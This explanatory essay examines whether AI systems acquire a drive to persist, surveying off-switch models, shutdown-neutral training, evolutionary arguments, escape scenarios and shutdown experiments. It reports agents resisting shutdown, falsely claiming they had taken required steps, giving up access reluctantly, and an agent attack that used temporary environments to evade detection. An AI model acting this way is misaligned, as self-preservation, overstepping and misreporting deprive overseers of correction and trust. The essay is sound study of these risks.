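Waiting is best because the owner will allow a good holiday and stop a bad one. Her decision gives the robot information it lacks, which makes a working off switch worth 4 to the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the owner always chooses correctly, the robot never loses by waiting. It gains if it is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

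The robot still has a reason to avoid accidents. Suppose lightning has a 40 per cent chance of cutting its power before it can book. Booking is then worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, because lightning is as likely to stop a good holiday as a bad one. The robot would therefore gain from a lightning rod. This gives it an instrumental drive to persist, but not a reason to resist its owner, since it gains nothing by disabling her switch.

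This result depends on how confident the robot is and how reliable its owner is. Let *p* be the robot's probability that the holiday is good, and *q* the probability that the owner judges it correctly, whether it is good or bad. Booking at once is worth 10(2*p* − 1), and waiting is worth 10(*p* + *q* − 1). If *p* is at least one half, waiting is better only when *q* is greater than *p*.

| Robot's confidence in the plan | Owner's reliability | Value of booking at once | Value of waiting | What the robot does |
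|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 2 | 6 | Waits |
| 60% | 70% | 2 | 3 | Waits |
| 60% | 50% | 2 | 1 | Books |
| 95% | 100% | 9 | 9.5 | Waits |
| 95% | 90% | 9 | 8.5 | Books |

In the last row, the owner is right nine times out of ten, but the robot still ignores her because it trusts its own judgement more. It would do the same even if its confidence were badly misplaced. At 100 per cent confidence, it would gain nothing from waiting even for an owner who was always right, so any delay would make it book without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off with a more realistic model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

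Sometimes we would want the robot to ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch. But an overconfident AI might treat competent adults the same way.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot permanently unsure of what its owner wants, because it would then have to discount good evidence and would serve her less well. This loss grows as the robot has more options. The model also assumes that the robot can learn what she wants only from whether she uses the switch. If it could find out another way, it might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

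The game's biggest assumption is that the robot wants what its owner wants, which is much of the goal of AI alignment. Still, the game is a counterexample to the idea that any capable planner will resist being switched off.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) suggests making the agent's preference about shutdown depend on the instruction, so that a request to shut down means the person prefers shutdown. It represents this with layered utilities, where no gain in a lower layer can make up for a loss in a higher one. If obeying the request is in a higher layer than the task, the task's value doesn't affect whether the agent stops, so an agent with accounts worth 1,000 would stop as readily as one with accounts worth 100. The paper acknowledges that such preferences would be hard for an agent to learn from data about people's choices.

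### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's theorem applies to agents that prefer what happens when the shutdown button is pressed to what happens when it isn't, or the reverse. He proposes training agents that have no such preference. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024), the agent has preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. It would prefer collecting three coins in an hour to collecting two in an hour, but would have no preference between either of these and collecting ten coins in a day.

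Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. Someone indifferent between two jobs would take whichever paid an extra pound. Someone torn between becoming a surgeon and becoming a pianist may have no preference between them, and an extra pound wouldn't change that. An agent that lacks a preference in this way about how long it runs should have no reason to spend resources on making its run longer or shorter, so Thornley and colleagues expect that it wouldn't spend them on resisting shutdown.

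To train such an agent, they have it play the same small game repeatedly and give it less reward for choosing a run length it has chosen before. The agent does best by varying the length at random while collecting as many coins as it can in each run. They call an agent neutral if it chooses evenly among the lengths, and useful if it collects a large share of the coins available at the length it chose.

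In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested the method on game-playing agents and on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The game-playing agents were 11 or 18 per cent more useful than conventionally trained ones, depending on the learning algorithm. The language models scored close to the maximum for usefulness.

Cullen and colleagues then gave the language models a situation unlike those in training, in which they could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. Qwen's average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 before training to 0.30 after, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, influencing shutdown was each model's most likely choice on more than half of the prompts. After training, this was true of 1 per cent of prompts for Qwen and almost none for Llama.

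These results are encouraging because the training carried over to a new kind of situation. But 0.30 is still a high probability for behaviour we want to prevent. If an agent had an independent 30 per cent chance of interfering at each opportunity, it would have about a 97 per cent chance of interfering at least once in ten opportunities. It is also unclear whether the method would work as well on much more capable models.

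Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents worse at their jobs. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button to extend the run and collect 100. A neutral agent chooses between these at random, so it averages 50.5 coins when it could have collected 100. By the official measure it is still fully useful, since it collects everything available in whichever run it chooses. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. That reasoning ignores how not paying makes jail more likely, just as the agent ignores its influence on how long it runs.

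Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues are aware of this problem. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends partly on what would end the run. If a person is trying to stop the agent, we may be glad that it doesn't value the extra coins. But an agent that controls a hospital's heating should prevent a crash if it can, and one without preferences about how long it runs would have no reason to use any resources to do so. The robot in the off-switch game handles this better because it protects itself from lightning but not from its owner.

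### Long tasks and obstacles

Drexler and Boudry rely partly on the fact that many AI systems do one short task and then stop. A reader of Boudry's essay replied that agents now pursue goals, and that the length of the tasks they can handle doubles about every seven months. The reader expects agents with fairly coherent identities and long-term goals to arrive soon.

Long tasks give an agent more to lose from being stopped. If someone stops it five months into a six-month project, its progress may be lost, which increases its incentive to continue. But if the agent keeps its memory in clear notes that another model can read, a replacement can take over easily, and the agent has less reason to resist than it would if no other model could use its memory.

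Nate Soares, who helped develop the model with the universe of bits, thinks that long tasks also change what kind of agent we get. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he argues that unexpected problems will keep coming up in a large engineering project, so an AI that completes one has to keep finding new ways to reach the same target. Soares says that such an AI wants the target "in the behaviorist sense", whatever is happening inside it. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

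Soares thinks an AI that is good at long tasks but lacks this sort of wanting would be close to a contradiction. The AI may also pursue a different target from the one its developers intended. If they discover the mistake and try to shut the AI down, they become another obstacle for it to get around.

*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences. But Soares's argument doesn't require AI to have desires like ours, because an unfeeling agent that reliably gets around obstacles would be just as hard to stop.

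The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a better objection in the discussion reproduced in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. A language model asked for X will already suggest ways to get X and adapt them when something goes wrong, so by Soares's definition it wants X. But people can make it want Y by changing the prompt, and they don't usually worry about an AI whose wants are so easy to change. Christiano thinks the argument appears to work only because it switches between two meanings of "want".

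Another commenter describes how an AI might complete a six-month project without wanting the result. People could review its work an hour at a time and reward the actions that seem likely to help. The AI might then learn to do an hour's work that a reviewer would approve of, while the reviewer keeps the long-term aim in mind. The commenter concedes that developers could lose this advantage if they relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which can reward the AI for the outcome without anyone judging each step.

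It also matters what the agent counts as an obstacle. A good builder will work around bad weather, late deliveries and a missing permit, but will stop if the client cancels the job. The builder is persistent, but only in carrying out what the client wants. An agent could learn the same distinction. A later review of Soares's post suggests that an AI could want to finish a project while caring more about acting with integrity. Soares's argument is strongest for an agent that has learned to get the result however it can, because that agent has not learned to treat a cancelled job differently from a missing permit.

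### Wanting to live, learned from text

Language models might also get a drive to persist from their training data. They learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by or about people who badly want to stay alive. AI didn't go through natural selection, as Zador and LeCun wrote in 2019, but the ancestors of the people who wrote the text did. A model could therefore learn to behave as if it had a survival instinct even if nobody selected models for survival.

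Drexler recognises this in his essay, and thinks such behaviour depends on context and is easier to change than a drive on which the whole system depends. That seems plausible and gives developers reason for hope. But a model playing a character who fears being switched off could still do real damage if it had the right tools. It would act as if it had a drive to persist for as long as it played the part, and its developers might not know which situations would prompt it to start.

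People can easily confuse this with the other kinds of drive. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines a story about a chatbot test told by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. A company email then said the chatbot was being shut down because the company no longer shared that aim, and explained how the chatbot might copy itself to a new server. Hinton concluded, "They want to survive like we do."

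When the magazine asked him whether the chatbot really had a survival instinct, Hinton appealed to the subgoals that any sufficiently intelligent agent would form. His argument supports an instrumental drive to survive, whereas people usually want to live for its own sake. The chatbot might also have been continuing a familiar story in which a machine learns of its fate and escapes. The scenario fits all of these explanations, and the instruction to pursue one goal at all costs makes an instrumental drive especially easy to produce.

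Developers can try to influence what a model takes from human writing. Anthropic tries to do this with a constitution for its Claude models, which describes their intended character and values. It published the constitution in January 2026 and uses it in training. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine the ability of the people legitimately responsible for it to correct, retrain or shut it down. Claude may disagree openly, but shouldn't resist by deception or sabotage. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken beliefs or bad values without knowing it.

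Anthropic goes further than the off-switch game, because it wants Claude to accept correction even when Claude is confident that it is right. It encourages Claude to consider what memory and continuity mean for it, without assuming that they must mean the same as for a human, and doesn't require Claude to have no feelings about its own continuation. If a model can learn to fear shutdown from human characters, it can perhaps learn to accept shutdown from the character that Anthropic describes. But by Drexler's reasoning, that acceptance could also depend on context.

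## Whether competition or human choice decides which AI systems last

A developer can train its own model to accept shutdown, but this won't matter much if everybody uses a rival's model that resists it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, thinks competition will lead to something like this. Boudry and Friederich disagree because they think people decide which AI systems to copy and mostly want obedient ones.

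### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must tend to inherit those differences. Each condition is necessary, and together they are sufficient. None of them requires genes or living things, so software could meet them too.

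Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will shape AI development because there are many AI systems, some do better than others, and companies copy the features of the successful ones. In his main scenario, a careful company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less careful company tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus a few more profitable things, so it tends to do better and other companies imitate it. People also supervise agents less over time. After a year of good advertising campaigns, an agent might get a vaguer brief and access to a bank account. Hendrycks expects the most successful agents to become deceptive and power-seeking, and many of them to protect themselves from being switched off. He thinks this could happen quickly because software may go through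 a generation in minutes.

A small advantage is enough for one kind of agent to spread through a market if nothing opposes it. Suppose lax agents start with a tenth of the market and multiply 1.1 times as fast as strict ones each generation. They will have about half the market after 23 generations, which is less than two years if a generation takes a month. But if regulators or angry customers remove more than about 9 per cent of the lax agents in each generation, their share will shrink instead. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so we can't use them to predict which kind of agent will win.

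Hendrycks also uses "selfish" unusually broadly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote, applies the word to any trait that expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. One example is an AI that helps people develop more intelligent models that happen to be harder to interpret, which it could do without any drive to persist. Hendrycks says the agents in his scenario would preserve themselves because they need to keep functioning to achieve their goals, which is Omohundro's argument. Competition could make such agents common, but their drive to persist would still be instrumental.

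### Domesticated AI

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that a process can meet them and still be only slightly Darwinian. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who compares evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how accurately their members copy themselves and how much an individual's success depends on its own characteristics. In the clearest cases, individuals inherit their traits from a few parents, with small random changes. Empires are marginal because they compete and grow but don't clearly reproduce. Most computer viruses are marginal too, since they reproduce but don't mutate.

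AI development differs greatly from the clearest cases of natural selection. Much of the variation in living things comes from copying errors, even though cells correct nearly all of them, leaving at most about one per ten billion base pairs of DNA copied. Computers also copy files very accurately, and Boudry and Friederich say Hendrycks leaves it unclear whether new AI variants would come from errors or from designers. Companies also borrow ideas from competitors, so a model can inherit features from outside its own lineage, and engineers sometimes replace a whole design at once. Most importantly, the people who select AI systems can think ahead.

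This is why Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domesticated animals. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. In the wild, an animal that looks after itself usually leaves more offspring, but people may put down a dog that attacks them before it breeds.

Hendrycks deliberately ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold. But they think Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, and then predicts selfishness as if the selection were blind. This criticism is fair, because the pressure toward bad behaviour in his scenario comes from what companies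 reward, and they could reward something else.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. An army could select AI systems for how well they kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight. An AI system could also work out what its developers want and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so the deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would need many generations of AI systems, each a little more selfish than the last, without the designers stopping the trend.

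That is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it is less reassuring for developers. A drive to persist could first appear for another reason, such as a long-term goal or something the model learned from human writing. If developers then discarded every model that openly resisted shutdown, they would keep both the models that accepted it and those that hid their resistance, so selection could help conceal a drive it hadn't created.

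### Safety in a competitive market

Hendrycks could reply that companies have little choice, because a company that selects for safety will lose to one that doesn't. Boudry and Friederich answer that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, although critics once predicted that competition would erode its safety standards.

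Boudry and Friederich admit that general-purpose AI can fail in far more ways than a nuclear reactor, whose regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures such as loss of coolant. They also admit that AI developers don't fully understand how their systems work. But they point out that plant breeders knew nothing about DNA for most of history and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident, yet were still choosing the plants they wanted.

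A poisonous potato makes someone ill fairly soon, though, and plane crashes make the news. A tendency to resist shutdown might not show until somebody tries to shut the system down, and customers can't avoid a fault they don't know about. Aviation is therefore a better guide to AI faults that appear early and often than to faults that stay hidden.

People have already brought one AI model back from retirement. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users had grown attached to the older model and protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

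GPT-4o's friendly manner helped it last about six months longer, so in a very loose sense the model had an as-if drive to persist. A cocker spaniel's floppy ears help its breed last in the same way. Boudry and Friederich say we could describe the spaniel's genes as cleverly manipulating breeders, but we don't need to, because human taste already explains why breeders like the ears. Human taste also explains why GPT-4o's friendliness helped it last, so we don't need to describe the model as having a drive.

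The case also shows that users and developers may want different things. In April 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. If users alone decided which models lasted, they might keep some that their developers considered faulty.

### Breeding for intelligence

Livestock breeders mostly want traits that don't help an animal escape, such as higher milk yield. In *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that the traits people want in AI may help it escape. They discuss AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control.

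They don't think breeding is safe either. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may also help the systems deceive people and escape human control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of the paper published by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that a system needn't be as intelligent as a human to be dangerous. The rabies virus, for example, has no intelligence but manipulates the mammals it infects.

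Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people have been breeding chess programs for ability for decades, and that the programs now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. This is good evidence that ability doesn't bring a desire to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas a general-purpose agent may be able to write software and persuade people. These abilities make the agent useful but would also help it escape if it had any reason to try. So Müller and colleagues seem right that breeding for intelligence can weaken control, even if it doesn't create a drive to persist.

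Müller and colleagues also doubt that AI has a breeder in the usual sense. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify them. Some people will choose versions that keep users hooked, and others versions that get past filters or attack computers. Boudry says this is still domestication, with many breeders instead of one. Medieval farmers didn't coordinate their breeding either. He adds that because the breeders have so many different aims, AI systems are less likely to converge on one selfish type. That may be true of the average system, but having many breeders also creates more chances for someone to produce a dangerous breed, and a single dangerous breed could be enough to cause serious harm.

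The two sides read the same experiments differently. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents. It repeatedly picks one, uses a language model to write a modified version and tests the result. Müller and colleagues think techniques like this are moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, which measure how well the agents fix bugs and solve coding problems, so an agent good at surviving but bad at coding would leave few descendants. He is right about this system, but that could change if the agents started choosing their own tests.

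*PNAS* later published a shorter version of Boudry's criticism with a response, *Reply to Boudry*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that as AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour and could easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry agrees that this carries some risk, but says dog breeders were in the same position for thousands of years. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a breeder who misses a fault in one dog ends up with one bad litter, while a company may run millions of copies of a model with the same fault.

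Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. They want regulators to act on the worst outcomes that experts consider possible, because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse. Boudry objects that this ignores the harm that caution can do. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of rare blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots. Even so, he supports banning the release of self-replicating AI agents. The two sides therefore agree on the main policy and disagree mostly about how soon we will need it.

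### AI outside human control

No AI lineage was known to be reproducing outside human control by late 2026. In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents had already broken into other people's systems and out of their own, but that full escape was still hypothetical. His main example was an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Perrigo (2026), in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, thought the attack suggested that an escape could be coming. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, reports that Anthropic has also warned that AI may soon replicate itself, but he considers the threat less new than it seems.

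Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other machines to do so. They accept that evolution didn't produce this behaviour, but they think it could let uncontrolled evolution start. For that to happen, the copies would have to keep running, differ from one another and pass on the differences. A reader of Boudry's essay thought the Hugging Face attack had already blurred the line between domesticated and feral AI, because the agents used a swarm of temporary environments to avoid detection. But temporary environments that serve a single attack aren't a lineage.

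Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to ask of each AI deployment, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would check for five properties:

- The system can create new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code carry over from one instance to the next.
- Something changes what carries over, such as fine-tuning or self-modification.
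- Some versions do better than others, for instance on benchmarks, in the market or at avoiding removal.
- The system can act on the outside world, perhaps through a web browser or rented servers.

They also want developers to keep records of each system's ancestry and to prevent agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own. These measures seem useful because regulators could check most of them without knowing whether an AI wants anything. But the proposed thresholds are a list of safeguards, such as running agents in isolated environments and testing beforehand whether they can be shut down. The list doesn't specify how much copying or variation would be too much.

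If an agent escaped, it would start out feral rather than wild. Another of Boudry's readers observed that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because people bred their ancestors. An escaped AI might likewise keep much of its training for a while, but it might also be badly equipped to look after itself. Still, *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated species go feral, notes that many animals and plants have done so even though domestication can leave them less able to thrive in nature.

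Such a lineage could be hard to eliminate. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect control will select most strongly for whatever helps the agents escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees but expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently.

Imperfect control may still be worth having, as a simple model shows. Suppose each escaped agent makes three copies of itself, and defenders delete some of the copies before they can replicate.

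| Copies deleted in time | Surviving copies per agent | Average size of the whole outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3 | 1.4 agents |
| 70% | 0.9 | 10 agents |
| 60% | 1.2 | No limit |

The outbreak always dies out if defenders delete at least two thirds of the copies in time. A higher deletion rate also leaves fewer agents that could give rise to a version defenders can't detect. Raising the rate from 70 to 90 per cent makes such a version about seven times less likely to appear in a single outbreak. But if one does appear, the old deletion rate no longer applies, and defenders have to improve before it spreads. This is the arms race Boudry describes.

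### Programs that evolve

Researchers have watched software evolve without people choosing which programs reproduce, though only in closed environments. In the biologist Thomas Ray's system, Tierra, programs compete for memory and processor time while random mutations alter them. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) reports that Ray's programs diversified and developed symbiosis and parasitism. Nobody had designed the parasites, which relied on other programs to reproduce. But Ray had written the first self-copying program, so Tierra shows only what can happen after reproduction begins.

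Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started without any self-copying programs. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random characters. Only 10 of the 256 possible characters were instructions, so an average program contained two or three. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result and split it again. Some instructions copied characters from one place to another, so a program could rewrite itself or its neighbour. The experimenters gave the programs no goal or reward.

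In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs appeared and took over within 16,000 rounds. One of them copied itself backwards onto its neighbour, which worked because its code read the same in both directions. To find out where such programs came from, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues labelled all of the roughly 8 million characters in one soup of programs. When no self-copying program appeared, about 3 million of the labels remained. When one did appear, a few labels suddenly dominated. Self-copying programs also appeared when the experimenters turned off random mutation, because the programs still changed one another.

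These results support Freestone's claim that behaviour which looks purposeful can arise without a purpose. The programs had at most an as-if drive, since nothing in their 64 characters represented survival. Their environment was also unusually favourable, because any program could overwrite its neighbour, which ordinary operating systems are designed to prevent, and the experimenters supplied the computer and electricity.

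Even in favourable environments, self-copying programs don't always appear or last. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw one arise in a very simple language called SUBLEQ, where even the shortest handmade example is much longer than in the other languages they tested. They also describe an earlier experiment, Coreworld, in which researchers added a working self-copying program, but it died out because of its own copying errors.

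An escaped AI agent wouldn't have to arise from random characters, so the odds in these experiments are a poor guide to how likely an escape is. The experiments are more useful for judging what could happen after one. If agents copied themselves, passed on their differences, and competed for computers, we should expect some to exploit others, whatever their designers had intended.

### Selection inside a machine ecosystem

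Boudry and Friederich suggest that intelligent AI systems outside human control might plan their own evolution, so selection still wouldn't be blind. Systems theorist Forrest Landry argues in his theory of substrate-needs convergence that this couldn't work indefinitely, and Remmelt Ellen has defended the theory in many online discussions. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the theory applies only to AI that forms a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem, so it doesn't cover today's AI, which relies on people for chips and power.

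Will Petillo's summary, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, presents the argument in nine steps, which go roughly like this:

1. No system can fully sense, predict and control its surroundings, even if it is superintelligent.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that the system can't foresee.
3. Because of some of these effects, parts of the system will grow more than it intended.
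4. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the system's original goals.
5. Preventing this takes more control than any system can have.
6. Parts that serve their own needs therefore gradually replace the others.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The system therefore expands until it destroys all biological life, whatever values it started with.

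Suppose a faulty controller in an automated factory orders slightly too many spare parts for controllers like itself. If nobody corrects the fault, such controllers will become more common, although none of them wants to survive. Anything that makes the surroundings better for machines could spread in the same way, including conditions that would kill people. Petillo points out that making silicon wafers already requires deadly temperatures and chemicals.

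Ellen contrasts this with instrumental convergence, which concerns what an agent does to achieve its goals. Here, selection acts on side effects that the agent may not notice, so giving the agent good goals would not solve the problem.

One objection is that a single AI in charge of everything would have no competitors, so selection would have nothing to act on. Ellen replies that a human body is also a single thing, but cancer cells and viruses multiply inside it. This is a good reply, because an AI large enough to run mines, factories and power stations would have many parts. It shows that selection could happen inside a single AI, but not that the AI would lose control of that selection.

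The system might police its parts as an immune system polices a body. Copies of its software could compare themselves and switch off any that had changed. Ellen accepts that computers can correct errors in individual bits almost perfectly, but doubts that this works for more complicated faults, such as a harmful interaction between two pieces of software that each work properly. He adds that policing removes only the faults it can detect, leaving the others to spread. Animals evolved immune systems because they help animals survive, but a system that protected people at the expense of the machines' growth would burden the machines, so Ellen expects selection to remove it.

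Commenters on Petillo's post thought step 5 was the crux, and Petillo says that proving it is beyond the post's scope. In the discussion reproduced in *What if alignment is not enough*, one commenter argues that small errors needn't add up to a disaster, because engineers can devote extra resources to backups and safeguards. A defender of the theory replies that a Boeing aircraft lost a door panel in flight even though two earlier disasters had brought closer attention to safety. Petillo adds that people have a reason to notice damage they do to their environment, because they depend on it, while a self-sufficient AI wouldn't depend on the living world.

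These are good reasons to expect failures, but step 5 claims much more. Ellen defends it by arguing that a system can control only a small part of its effects on the world, while selection can act on all of them. But the system doesn't need to control every effect if it can remove harmful parts faster than they multiply, as with the escaped agents. Whether it could keep doing this for centuries depends on how quickly undetectable faults appear and how quickly it learns to detect them. Landry estimates that extinction would take less than 500 years. Ellen supports this figure partly by pointing out that machines could reproduce their hardware in days or months, but we can't tell from this which of the two rates would be higher.

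Another commenter argued that intelligent beings can restrain themselves for a very long time, as most Hindus in India have done by refusing to eat cattle for many centuries. Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, a very short time in human evolution, and that some people in India do slaughter or export cattle. He also said that cows and people need much the same environment, unlike machines and people. He thought almost all machines would have to restrain themselves, because the few that kept expanding could eventually kill everyone.

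Ellen's best point is the one about shared needs, since it gives people a reason to protect conditions that also suit cows. But not everyone has to show restraint, as long as those who do can stop the others. If 99 per cent of the machines wanted to protect people, they could use their far greater resources against the other 1 per cent. Ellen would say that they couldn't recognise every threat in time, which brings us back to step 5.

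A superintelligence that cared about people might also discover the argument for itself. One commenter thought that it would then shut itself down before it became dangerous. A defender of the theory replied that if the AI concluded that it couldn't remain safe for people, it might give up on them and pursue some other goal. That could happen if it valued the other goal more. But an AI that cared mainly about people would have no reason to abandon them on learning that its survival would eventually kill them. It would have a reason to shut itself down, or at least to leave its machines dependent on people.

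## What AI agents do when their own shutdown or replacement is at stake

Since late 2024, researchers have run many experiments in which an AI agent can do what people need only by accepting its own shutdown or replacement. That choice is a much smaller version of one that no AI system faces today, between people and the system's own machine ecosystem.

If an agent's drive to persist is instrumental, meaning it persists only to complete its task, the drive should disappear once the task is finished or someone else can be relied on to finish it. A final drive, to persist for its own sake, should remain. The most useful experiments therefore change either what happens to the agent or what happens to the task, and hold the other constant.

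### How often agents resist

Most earlier experiments covered only one or two kinds of decision, whereas *SurvAIval* covers nine. In each of its 142 scenarios, a simulated person leaves an agent to make a decision about itself and then stays silent. The agent may have to decide whether to accept shutdown, hand its work to a replacement, report its own mistake or give up access to a computer system. In one scenario, an agent in a hospital pharmacy has to file a safety report about its own dose checks, and filing it will get the agent deactivated. Another language model rates how far the agent went to avoid the outcome, and a fixed rule checks the record of what the agent did.

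Across 6,944 runs with 15 models, agents showed self-preservation in 26.4 per cent. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70 per cent of the self-preservation cases, the person never got the outcome they needed. Among the nine kinds of decision, accepting shutdown ranked near the middle for resistance. Agents resisted most often, in 69 per cent of runs, when they had to give up access or computing power.

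Much of this resistance would have looked like compliance to anyone who read only the conversation. In 35 per cent of the cases, the agent promised to take the necessary step and never did, and in another 9 per cent it falsely claimed to have taken a step.

Not all of this behaviour is clearly bad. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the second-highest rate, 61 per cent, but in 43 per cent of its cases it handed the decision back to the person. *SurvAIval* counts this as delay because the person had already delegated the decision, but many people would welcome an AI that preferred not to decide its own future. Some of the other cases come from limited ability, as when a model ends the conversation too early.

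The 26.4 per cent is also a poor guide to everyday use, because every scenario is built with at least seven of eight pressures that might encourage self-preservation, such as permanent deletion or the knowledge that nobody will review what the agent did.

By contrast, agents nearly always complied when they were simply asked to stop. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, took recordings of ordinary programming work, added a stop request at various points and observed what the agent did next. The requests gave different reasons, such as an emergency elsewhere or a cancelled task, and the agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator. In 63,000 tests of seven models, agents failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers.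 Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest rate in *SurvAIval*, failed to comply at most 1.1 per cent of the time in each of the three.

On the second set of tasks, removing the signature raised non-compliance from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent for Qwen 3.8 27B and from zero to 23 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5. Biyani and colleagues also hid false requests to stop in the files that agents were reading. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 requests, while Fable 5 stopped for one. An agent that obeyed every message telling it to stop would be very easy to sabotage, so ignoring an unsigned message can be sensible, and we can't treat all non-compliance as a sign of a drive to persist.

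### Unfinished work

In the best-known experiment on shutdown, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the user told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

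Thorstad doesn't find the original result surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He adds that nothing serious was at stake, that this was one study of one task, and that most of the remaining problem came from a single model.

A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models resisted shutdown because their instructions were unclear. The models were told to solve the problems and to allow shutdown, but not which mattered more. When the team ranked the orders and explained how to comply, the three leading models it tested stopped resisting. They still didn't resist when the team added that the model would be wiped and replaced. The models also complied every time if the shutdown request came after they had finished the problems.

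We would expect that last result from an instrumental drive, but it also fits the models being confused and having no drive at all. These explanations overlap. A model that gives the maths priority, and so treats the shutdown as an obstacle, is reasoning much as Omohundro's chess robot does, even if clearer wording would have changed its behaviour. The experiment does count against a final drive strong enough to override a clear instruction, because the threat of being wiped should have brought such a drive out.

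Agents in ordinary programming work gave similar reasons for carrying on. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, some said that the task came first or that it was nearly finished. One agent, running Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, was told to stop because its budget was running out and treated this as a reason to hurry. Others doubted that the request was genuine, but some confirmed the signature and continued anyway. On the first set of tasks, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent early in the work to 1.2 per cent near the end, as it might if agents cared about finishing, but there was no such rise on the other two sets.

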